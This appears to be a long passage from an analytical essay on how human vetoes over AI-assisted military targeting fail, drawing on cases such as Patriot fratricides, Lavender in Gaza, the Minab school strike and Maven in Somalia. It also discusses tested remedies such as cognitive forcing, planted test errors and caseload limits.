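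A veto would have saved the Tornado, and a short delay might have too. The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its course changed. The crew could have stopped the launch but had very little reason to, because they had trained to recognise threats rather than false alarms, and their battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace.

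On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a false ballistic-missile track appeared and the crew received an order to make their launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The crew had been relying on the standby setting to hold the missiles back, and did not realise that ending it would also end their chance to decide whether to fire. This is the danger of approval by exception, made worse because the crew apparently thought that another step remained before firing.

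The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in this war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about 4 false alarms alongside the 9 real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to be more involved, and the risk of such errors is a good reason to involve them.

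The *Vincennes* investigation is so useful because it had recordings. Several members of the crew remembered a descending aircraft, and without the tapes Fogarty would have had witnesses who agreed with one another and were wrong. But an official report can be accurate about the data and still leave out something embarrassing. The published version did not say that the ship had been in Iranian waters, a fact that Admiral William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged in 1992.

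### Lavender in Gaza

Nobody outside the Israeli military has comparable recordings from Gaza. The best-known account of the military's targeting software comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner, *Local Call*, published their testimony in April 2024.

The officers said that in the first weeks of the war Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 10 per cent were wrong. The army then let officers adopt the lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen a person. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and having "zero added value as a human".

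By this account, officers used those seconds mainly to check that the target was a man, because the militant groups had no women in their fighting ranks. That would catch some mistakes, such as when a woman was now using a militant's old phone. But the officers said the software also marked police and civil-defence workers, militants' relatives, and men who shared a militant's name, and checking the target's sex would miss nearly all of those errors.

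If the 10 per cent figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. If a fifth of them were women and the check caught every one, officers would reject 740 names and still approve 2,960 that were listed by mistake, or about 8 per cent of their approvals.

The error rate is uncertain because a sample of 300 would leave a margin of error of more than three percentage points either way, and because the result depends on who counts as a militant. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so 37,000 is not a count of strikes.

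The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also cite *Washington Post* reporting as evidence against the claim that officers approved targets in seconds.

These accounts may conflict less than they appear to. A rule can require an independent examination, and an overloaded officer can still spend only 20 seconds on it. Practice may also have differed between units, months and kinds of target. The testimony concerns low-ranking suspects early in the war, and officers may have given a senior commander's house far more attention. The denial describes what analysts must do, which is weak evidence of what they did.

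The accounts of six officers with direct experience are good evidence that some reviews were this cursory, particularly as admitting it reflects badly on them, but much weaker evidence of how common such reviews were. People are also poor at estimating short intervals from memory, just as the *Vincennes* crew misremembered an altitude. The software's logs would show when each officer opened and approved a file, so the military could settle how long the reviews took by releasing the times without the names.

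This testimony is also hard to reconcile with *Black Box Warfare*, in which Israeli military personnel were more reluctant to act on information from an AI system than from human officers. But those participants were considering a scenario, with no other cases waiting, while the officers in Gaza described commanders who wanted more targets every day.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Reported death tolls vary. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 deaths, including more than 100 children under 12, based on figures from UN and Iranian officials. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a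 Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Just Security reports that a preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible.

The outdated data is the best-established part of the story. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Satellite images show that a wall went up between them sometime from 2013 to 2016. The site later acquired three public entrances, a sports field, and blue and pink walls. According to The New York Times (2026), which spoke to people briefed on the preliminary findings, the Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed the data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war.

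At least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool in 2019, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine's office (2026) complained that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after 2019. If every reviewer consulted the same old record, the later approvals added almost nothing to the first as a check on the target.

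US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the United States struck 5,500 targets and Israel struck 3,400 in the first 12 days. It also reports, citing five people familiar with the matter, that both militaries used Maven.

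A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers could have had longer for each target because many could work at once and planners had prepared some targets long before the war. Still, Erfan, citing Bloomberg, reports that the order for an extensive assault came only in the last days of February, and that staff used Maven to cut the time for building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes.

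#### What Maven contributed

Maven's part in the strike on the school is much less clear. On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether the system had identified the building as a target, according to Air Force Times. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said Maven helped identify the highest-priority targets and choose weapons for them, but they were describing the campaign rather than this strike.

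The intelligence agency's label suggests that people had put the school on a list years earlier and that Maven at most carried it into a strike plan. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* take this view. According to the article, reviewers with only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Comparing old and new satellite photographs would have revealed the change, but military experts told Semafor it was unclear whether anyone had asked for one.

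Other writers put more of the blame on speed. Defense One argued in March that Maven had let the targeting process move faster than people could validate its steps, and that Central Command had apparently failed to check the label against the records of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that although AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, it sped up decisions based on it and left fewer chances to verify it.

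These accounts are compatible, since people can create an error and software can shorten the time to find it. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) goes well beyond the evidence. The article describes an unreleased review that reportedly listed reliance on Maven as one contributing factor, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

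According to a Bloomberg account relayed by Erfan, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If the staff and the company both described their positions accurately, the staff were relying on a check that Palantir had never promised. This would be an error of omission, in which the staff took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound.

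The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the imagery was seven years old. As in the warehouse example, even a faithful explanation would have been little help unless it included the date of the record.

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan interprets this as fixing the gap that contributed to the strike. That may be right, but companies often improve a product after an accident it did not cause. The new functions can also check only what the system can read, so they would not have found the 2019 note unless somebody had connected the tool that held it to Maven.

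#### Who reviewed the target

Many people could evidently have caught the mistake. The *New York Times* reported that many officers would have been responsible for verifying the data. It also reported that investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated label had reached Central Command, or whether the intelligence agency had newer information.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that senior officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. If that is right, Semafor's description of reviewers with little reason for doubt is incomplete. Both accounts could still be true if the warnings were about the target list in general. An officer would then have known that some entries were out of date but not which ones, and would have had to make time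 to check them all before vetoing the right ones.

According to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg investigation, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 per cent, the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. If each review took 20 minutes, one person could complete 24 in an eight-hour shift and a team of ten could complete 240, so even the old team could not have reviewed 1,000 targets in a day. But it might well have reviewed the Minab site in earlier years, since the building had been on the list throughout.

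Air Force Times, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that the school had its own website and was active on social media. An officer might have found it online in a few minutes, although she would have needed a reason to search for a school at that address. In the clinic example, the officer herself knew something that the software did not, but at Minab, what an analyst had known did not reach anyone who was about to approve the strike.

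#### The inquiry and the hearing

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. The Pentagon had not published the findings by late November.

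Until they appear, most of what is known about the approval comes from officials who leaked parts of the inquiry. They have access that outsiders lack, but each may want to shift the blame. An intelligence official gains if the public blames Maven, and an officer who supports Maven gains if the public blames the database. Anyone can look at the satellite images without relying on these officials, so the claim that the label was out of date is much better supported than any claim about what an officer saw or thought on the day.

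Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. Critics also warned that targeting could outpace people's ability to authenticate it. Minab is consistent with that warning but is an awkward test of it, because the bad label went uncorrected for years at ordinary working speed. More time on the final day would have helped only if somebody had used it to consult a fresh source.

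Steven Feldstein, a former US official, made a different criticism to O'Connor. He said that these systems mainly serve to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and do not address whether more strikes lead to victory. An officer who vetoes individual buildings cannot correct that either, because the campaign could still fail even if she rejected every wrong building on the list.

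### The report on a Chinese ship

People did catch a mistake during the same war. In the spring, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces planned to intercept the ship, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence on the cargo, and officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation.

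Catching this error was valuable because boarding a Chinese vessel on a false pretext could have caused a serious crisis, but the catch came late. The analyst who used the chatbot had the first chance to reject its answer and did not. The report then spread, and others began planning based on it.

The case differs from an officer's veto on a targeting screen because the commanders were dealing with a finished intelligence report. Once a chatbot's identification of some cargo is in such a report, it can look like an analyst's conclusion. Readers may not know to check it as they would a machine's output, and an approve-or-reject button at the end of the process would not alert them.

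The time available probably helped. A ship moves slowly and a boarding party needs a plan, so somebody has hours or days to ask where a claim came from, while the Patriot crew in Kuwait had a minute. A missed veto is also easier to correct at sea than after a Tomahawk has hit a school, because a commander can turn a boarding party around when new information arrives.

The evidence is fairly thin. CNN had four anonymous sources, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). Geo News, The Straits Times and the shipping site gCaptain (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*) all repeat CNN's account, so their articles don't make it more reliable. Sources may also exaggerate how close a near miss was.

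### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases cannot show whether AI-assisted targeting generally kills more civilians. Airwars, which records civilian casualties, tried to answer this question by looking at Somalia. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), Shabibi writes that Maven's computer-vision software reached Baledogle Airbase there in December 2017, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The study compares alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises the version in *The Intercept*. The last row is calculated from them.

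| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase came from there being more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for about 19.

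The higher toll could easily be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The shares differ by about six percentage points, with a standard error of about five. Deaths per strike are even less stable, because a single strike can kill ten people.

The rise in strikes is too large to be chance, and it could be an effect of Maven, which the Pentagon wanted partly to find more targets. But the rules had changed too. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill non-combatants (The Intercept, 2020). The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Amnesty International had blamed loosened rules of engagement for fatal mistakes well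 before anyone raised Maven's role (The Intercept, 2019).

The change of rules matters for a study of vetoes because it can raise civilian deaths even when officers' judgement and the software's recommendations stay the same. An officer who puts the chance of killing a civilian at 10 per cent would have to reject the strike under the near-certainty rule, but could approve it under a looser one.

The two causes are difficult to separate because the new rules came about nine months before Maven, within the "before" period. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven arrived would hold the main rule roughly constant, but it would leave few strikes to count. A comparison with a country where Maven arrived and the rules stayed the same would be better.

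Which deaths the study counts is also somewhat unclear. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an earlier summary of the whole campaign since 2007, gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths, counting only reports that Airwars graded as fair or that US forces confirmed. The two periods in the new study add up to 104, so it presumably includes weaker reports or newer assessments. According to the earlier summary, US forces had confirmed only 5 deaths. Because official and outside counts differ so much, a change in how thoroughly people reported deaths could look like a change in the number of deaths.

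Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is sound. The data do not show that Maven increased harm, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. The data also concern an early version of the technology. Google was Maven's first technology partner and Palantir took over after Google withdrew in 2018, so the software that arrived in December 2017 was very different from the system that US forces used in Iran. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30 per cent accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10 per cent. Palantir told Airwars and *The Intercept* that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but its statement does not address the Somali figures.

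Shabibi also describes a case from Syria that gives more detail about how a person used Maven's output. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who told NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

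If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, as it was built to do, and the commander made the fatal inference that the people in it were hostile. A veto over the detection would not have helped. The commander needed information about who was in the vehicle, in the middle of a raid and probably with very little time.

### Vetoes that leave no trace

All but one of these cases became known because something went badly wrong. When an officer rejects a bad recommendation, there is usually no damage, no casualties and no inquiry. Accidents are therefore a biased sample of veto decisions, and the same number of accidents can be consistent with very different levels of human control.

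Two hypothetical units each hit 10 wrong buildings in a month. In the first, the software recommended 100 wrong buildings and officers vetoed 90. In the second, it recommended 10 and officers approved them all. Newspapers would report 10 wrong strikes by each unit. Even an investigator who fully reconstructed one of those strikes could not tell from it whether the unit's officers had prevented 90 others or none.

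Testimony suits this problem better because an officer can describe ordinary days as well as disastrous ones. This is the main value of the Lavender officers' statements, despite their anonymity. A before-and-after study such as Airwars' covers many strikes, including uneventful ones, but only those that went ahead. To learn how often people stopped a strike, a researcher would also need records of the recommendations that people rejected.

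The US military may not be able to say how many machine recommendations its officers rejected in past wars. When Airwars and *The Independent* asked about particular airstrikes, a spokesperson said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in them, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without knowing which strikes involved a machine's recommendation, the military could not count the recommendations that its officers turned down.

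## How vetoes fail and which repairs have been tested

Without records of rejected recommendations, nobody can say which failure of the veto is most common. Separating the failures by cause is still useful, because a repair for one may do nothing for another. For example, a longer explanation will be of little use to an officer who has 20 seconds per building, and an extra hour will not help her if every document she can open contains the same mistake.

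### Failures before the officer decides

Under approval by exception, silence counts as approval, so a strike goes ahead whether the operator wants it or is merely distracted. The Patriot crew that shot down Lieutenant White's aircraft lost its veto in much this way. The same problem can arise under approval by consent if a unit passes an unreviewed building to the next shift marked "no objections", because the next officer may assume that a colleague has assessed it.

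The software also determines which options the officer can consider. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, distinguishes this from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, the software removes the alternatives first, and the commander can only approve what is left. Training her to be more sceptical would help with automation bias, but she cannot find out which buildings the software removed by doubting the one it shows her. The agenda-setter model leads to a similar result when the proposer has its own aims.

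Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer, gives an example from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's software was searching hotel camera footage for a particular person, who left by a side exit with a lowered head and a simple disguise. The software ranked that camera's footage below more confident matches from elsewhere. After another sensor suggested the person had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised the person by an uneven walk. This is one anecdote, but the analyst could correct the error only because the low-ranked footage was still available and the other sensor had prompted a search.

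A high volume of recommendations shortens each review and can also make the information out of date by the time an officer sees it. Suppose the software sends 60 recommendations an hour and the officer can review 50. After eight hours, 80 are waiting, and a new one will wait 96 minutes. If it inferred that a commander was in a building from the location of a phone, the phone may have left by then. The officer can clear the queue by spending less time on each case, or she can keep reviewing as carefully as before and rely on outdated evidence.

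Even a reviewer with enough time can miss an error if everything she consults comes from one outdated record, as apparently happened at Minab. The recommendation, its explanation and the supporting file may then be consistent with one another even though all are wrong.

### Failures in the review itself

An officer may doubt a recommendation and approve it anyway because rejecting it takes more work. In Talbert's example, questioning a target on screen takes five clicks and approving it takes one. A wrongful veto can also bring more blame than a wrongful approval, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, where wrongful vetoes carry a penalty. Redesigning the screen would remove the extra clicks but not the penalty, and Talbert doubts that any interface can protect judgement in a unit that punishes hesitation.

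Some officers will instead reject good advice. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* describes an experiment in which 57 master's students each read eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center. The researchers attributed the final recommendation to either a human expert or an AI algorithm. Students tended to disagree with it when they thought it came from AI. They were reacting to the label, which is a poor reason for a veto. The experiment does not show how officers treat targeting software. The cadet experiment by Kahn and colleagues does not show this either, because its count of rejected good advice is unreliable.

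Overriding a machine can also be dangerous. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier. The flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck, and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual instructs pilots to stay "out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely. The Navy can justify this because every launch follows the same physics and the Navy soon learns whether the computer was right, but an army has neither advantage when software recommends a building as a target.

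Skills fade when software does most of the work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away an operator's routine practice but leaves her to handle the hardest cases. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues offers some evidence from medicine. In colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of procedures before the centres introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes could explain part of the drop.

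### Blame without control

When an officer approves a bad strike, the log records her name, whether or not she could have known that the strike was wrong. She can then become what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

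Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators inferred from other readings that there was too much water, so they shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a headline. A presidential commission later recommended better control-room design but also wrote that human failures had turned a minor incident into a major accident.

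The operators did override a safety system that was working, so they deserved some of the blame. They did so because instruments that other people had chosen misled them. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude had to control the aircraft. Their loss of skill probably contributed to the crash, and they received most of the public blame.

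Elish chose these accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often it happens. In accidents involving autonomous vehicles, by contrast, people often blame the software and overlook how the driver misused it, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* by Kahn and colleagues. Some headlines about Minab also blamed AI. A commander or contractor who wants to avoid scrutiny could therefore point to either the officer's approval or the software.

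### When every approval is lawful

All these failures lead to wrong decisions about particular cases. Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany describe a harm that could occur even if every review were correct. International humanitarian law does not require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and strike every target the law allowed, a limit that software weakens.

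Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If an army attacks all the human-identified targets but only a tenth of the AI-generated ones, and each strike kills one civilian, civilian deaths rise from 100 to 1,825 a year. If a lawyer finds each death proportionate to the military gain, an officer who reviews every strike accurately has no reason under the rules to veto any of them.

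Shereshevsky says the argument is theoretical. He leaves open whether, without the software, armies in a bitter urban war would destroy much less or would still attack as many targets as their staff could find. Airwars' figures for Somalia roughly fit the argument, but they cannot separate the software's effect from that of looser rules.

He and Shany discuss a remedy that would change the law on proportionality. The law could presume a software-assisted strike unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed number, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Somebody would have to define "high-value", and an enemy who knew the number could put more civilians near its fighters. A commander could act sooner than the law could change by limiting the total number of strikes, which someone reviewing single buildings cannot do.

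### Whether a weak veto is better than none

Some critics think that requiring human review can do harm by itself. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the human overseer. They also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to that person. Green proposes that an agency must first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works.

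One counterargument is that even a weak veto catches some errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues use their results from Allegheny County to argue against complete automation, because staff there were free to contradict the tool, which reduced the effect of its fault. This is an exception to Green's first claim, though the staff had correct records to consult.

Much of the disagreement depends on what would happen without the veto. If an army is going to use the software anyway, the quick reviewer from the earlier example, who stops 10 of 100 wrong strikes, is better than no reviewer, provided that the 45 right strikes she also stops matter much less than the wrong ones. But the army might otherwise have made 200 strikes by older methods, with 8 per cent of them wrong, and a minister might have agreed to the software only because an officer would review each strike. In that case, the software hits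 90 wrong buildings even with the quick reviewer, compared with 16 under the old methods. Green's argument is therefore strongest when a government is deciding whether to adopt or expand a system, and weakest as a reason to remove reviewers from one already in use.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Sceptical learning, in which the officer judges first, uses a cognitive forcing function, a step at the moment of decision that makes people think through the case. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early online test with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong a quarter of the time.

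Some participants saw the advice and its explanation immediately. Others answered first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click to see it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its advice immediately followed it 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent in the other three designs combined. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 per cent, still far below the 49 per cent among people who had no AI.

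Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Overall accuracy at picking the ingredient was about the same with forcing (57 per cent) as when people saw the advice immediately (56 per cent). If accuracy rose by 19 points on the quarter of questions with wrong advice, it must have fallen on the others. The published averages imply a drop from about 72 to 67 per cent when the advice was right. At those rates, forcing improves overall accuracy only when more than about a fifth of the advice is wrong. An army might still accept lower overall accuracy, because it would consider a wrong strike worse than a wrongful veto. Users also rated the forcing designs as more complex, which gives a busy unit a reason to switch them off.

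A more recent approach, tested in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), has a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The procedure was more accurate on all ten, by 4.45 percentage points in the pooled estimate. The researchers calculated these results by recombining answers that people had already given without AI; they did not run the procedure live.

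For a veto the details are less reassuring than the average. The table covers only cases in which the AI contradicted the first person.

| Who settles the disagreement | Rejected the AI when it was wrong | Rejected the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 80% | 66% |
| A second person, without seeing it | 47% | 29% |

The second person separates wrong advice from right advice slightly better (a gap of 18 points compared with 14) but lets through many more of the AI's errors. Accuracy rises because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time, so there was more to gain from accepting its correct answers. The method weights both kinds of mistake equally, which few people would do for strikes.

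An army could keep the independent judgements and change the rule for disagreements. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recommended strikes are wrong, and a reviewer who has not seen the recommendations would object to 60 per cent of the wrong strikes and 20 per cent of the right ones. If her objection is final, she stops 60 wrong strikes and 180 right ones. If an equally good colleague breaks the tie, they stop 36 wrong strikes and 36 right ones. The tie-breaker has to review 240 cases, or 24 per cent of the total, near the lower end of the 22 to 49 per cent that Berger and colleagues found. Letting one objection stop the strike prevents 24 more wrong strikes but also blocks 144 more right ones, so it is the better rule if a wrong strike is more than six times as bad as a wrongful veto.

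None of the ten datasets was military. In the aircraft experiments with civilians and cadets, everyone who received advice had answered first, so those experiments cannot show whether answering first made a difference. Talbert proposes a weaker version for targeting, in which the analyst sees the recommendation immediately but the confidence score only after she has recorded an initial judgement. This would take less time, but she would already know the recommendation when making that judgement.

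### Planting known errors

Reviewers who rarely see errors get worse at finding them. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 picture in 100 did. Airports partly address this problem with X-ray software that occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into a real bag and then shows the screener whether she caught it. This keeps threats from becoming too rare and lets managers measure a miss rate, which they could never do with real weapons.

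A targeting unit could test an officer by planting false recommendations among the real ones, each giving plausible but false reasons to strike a building the unit knows to be civilian. An officer who caught 30 of 42 would have a measured catch rate of 71 per cent, with a margin of error from about 56 to 83 per cent. A test of this size is precise enough to identify an officer who approves everything, but not to rank two careful ones.

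The extra cases take little time if they make up 1 per cent of the work. A bigger problem is that people who expect more errors need less evidence before objecting, so they also see more errors where there are none. The unit would therefore also have to count vetoes of recommendations known to be good. It would need a reliable block between the planted cases and the weapons so that a missed veto in the test could never lead to a real strike. The airport system is in daily use, but baggage screeners look for an object in a picture, while an officer may have to notice that a record is six years old.

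### Safer defaults and reasons for approval

A rule that no response means no action keeps silence from counting as approval. The US Air Force adopted such a rule, which it called positive control, for its nuclear bombers in the 1950s. Crews flew towards their targets but turned back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue, so a broken radio would cancel an attack rather than start one. Simulator studies give mixed evidence on whether requiring a human's consent works better than letting the machine act unless a human objects.

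Waiting for consent delays more strikes when reviewers often fail to answer. Suppose an officer fails to answer 2 per cent of 1,000 recommendations, and 5 per cent of those are wrong. Waiting for consent then holds back 19 right strikes and 1 wrong one. Except in air defence, this can still be worthwhile, because the officer can usually approve a delayed strike an hour later but cannot take back one that has happened.

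Requiring a reason for approvals as well as vetoes makes the effort of each more equal. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the recommendation, which made agreeing slightly easier. Talbert proposes that whoever authorises a strike write one sentence on why this target meets the criteria now, and that the strike be paused if they cannot. In a 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students flying a simulated aircraft made fewer automation-bias errors when they expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports Talbert's proposal only indirectly, because expecting to answer to somebody afterwards is different from writing a reason.

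At 20 seconds per sentence, 300 approvals would take an hour and 40 minutes. Talbert accepts that people under pressure will find ways around the rule and that following it could become a ritual. An auditor could look for officers who paste the same sentence into every file, but if a language model drafted the reasons, both the rule and the audit would fail. The proposal also needs a commander who treats a paused strike as good work. Talbert reports no trial of the proposal.

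### Checking an independent source

A second source helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose a target record is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and a fresh photograph would fail to reveal the mistake in 20 per cent of those cases. If the two fail independently, 2 per cent of records contain an undetected error. If half of the supposedly fresh photographs are copies from the original file, and so cannot reveal the mistake, the figure is 6 per cent. If all of them are copies, it is 10 per cent, and the time the officer spends checking them is wasted.

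*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to seeing whether two sources agree. In the experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that combined separate assessments of the photographs and the written specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

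Participants who saw the assessments agree followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong. Seeing them disagree did not change what people decided. Mishra and colleagues suggest displaying the separate assessments only when they conflict, along with a statement of what the conflict means for reliability. In most real systems, agreement is some evidence that the advice is right, so trusting it is often reasonable. The experiment deliberately made agreement uninformative. Agreement within a targeting file is also uninformative if the video label and written summary both derive from one old record. An officer would need to see where each item came from before treating their agreement as evidence.

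Armies already have a legal reason to make such checks, because the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, divides the use of these systems into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location, and considers precautions at each stage. The division is useful because a check at one stage can be mistaken for a check at another. For example, a new drone image may confirm that a phone's owner is in the building without showing that he is a militant.

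Checking an independent source can take minutes, as with a school's website, or hours, as with another satellite pass. In the case of the Chinese ship, somebody had enough time to discover that the report was false. Unlike a general instruction to be sceptical, a good independent source should cause few wrongful vetoes, because it gives the officer a specific fact. It will still cause some, such as when an old sign over a door makes a militia's store look like a shop.

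### Caseloads and training

Limiting how many cases each person reviews protects the time for each one. For decades, US federal rules have limited technicians who examine cervical smears by microscope to 100 slides in 24 hours. Laboratories must also have a qualified person re-examine at least 10 per cent of negative smears, which catches missed cancers that nobody would otherwise look for. In targeting, the equivalent would be to re-examine a sample of approved strikes before they went ahead.

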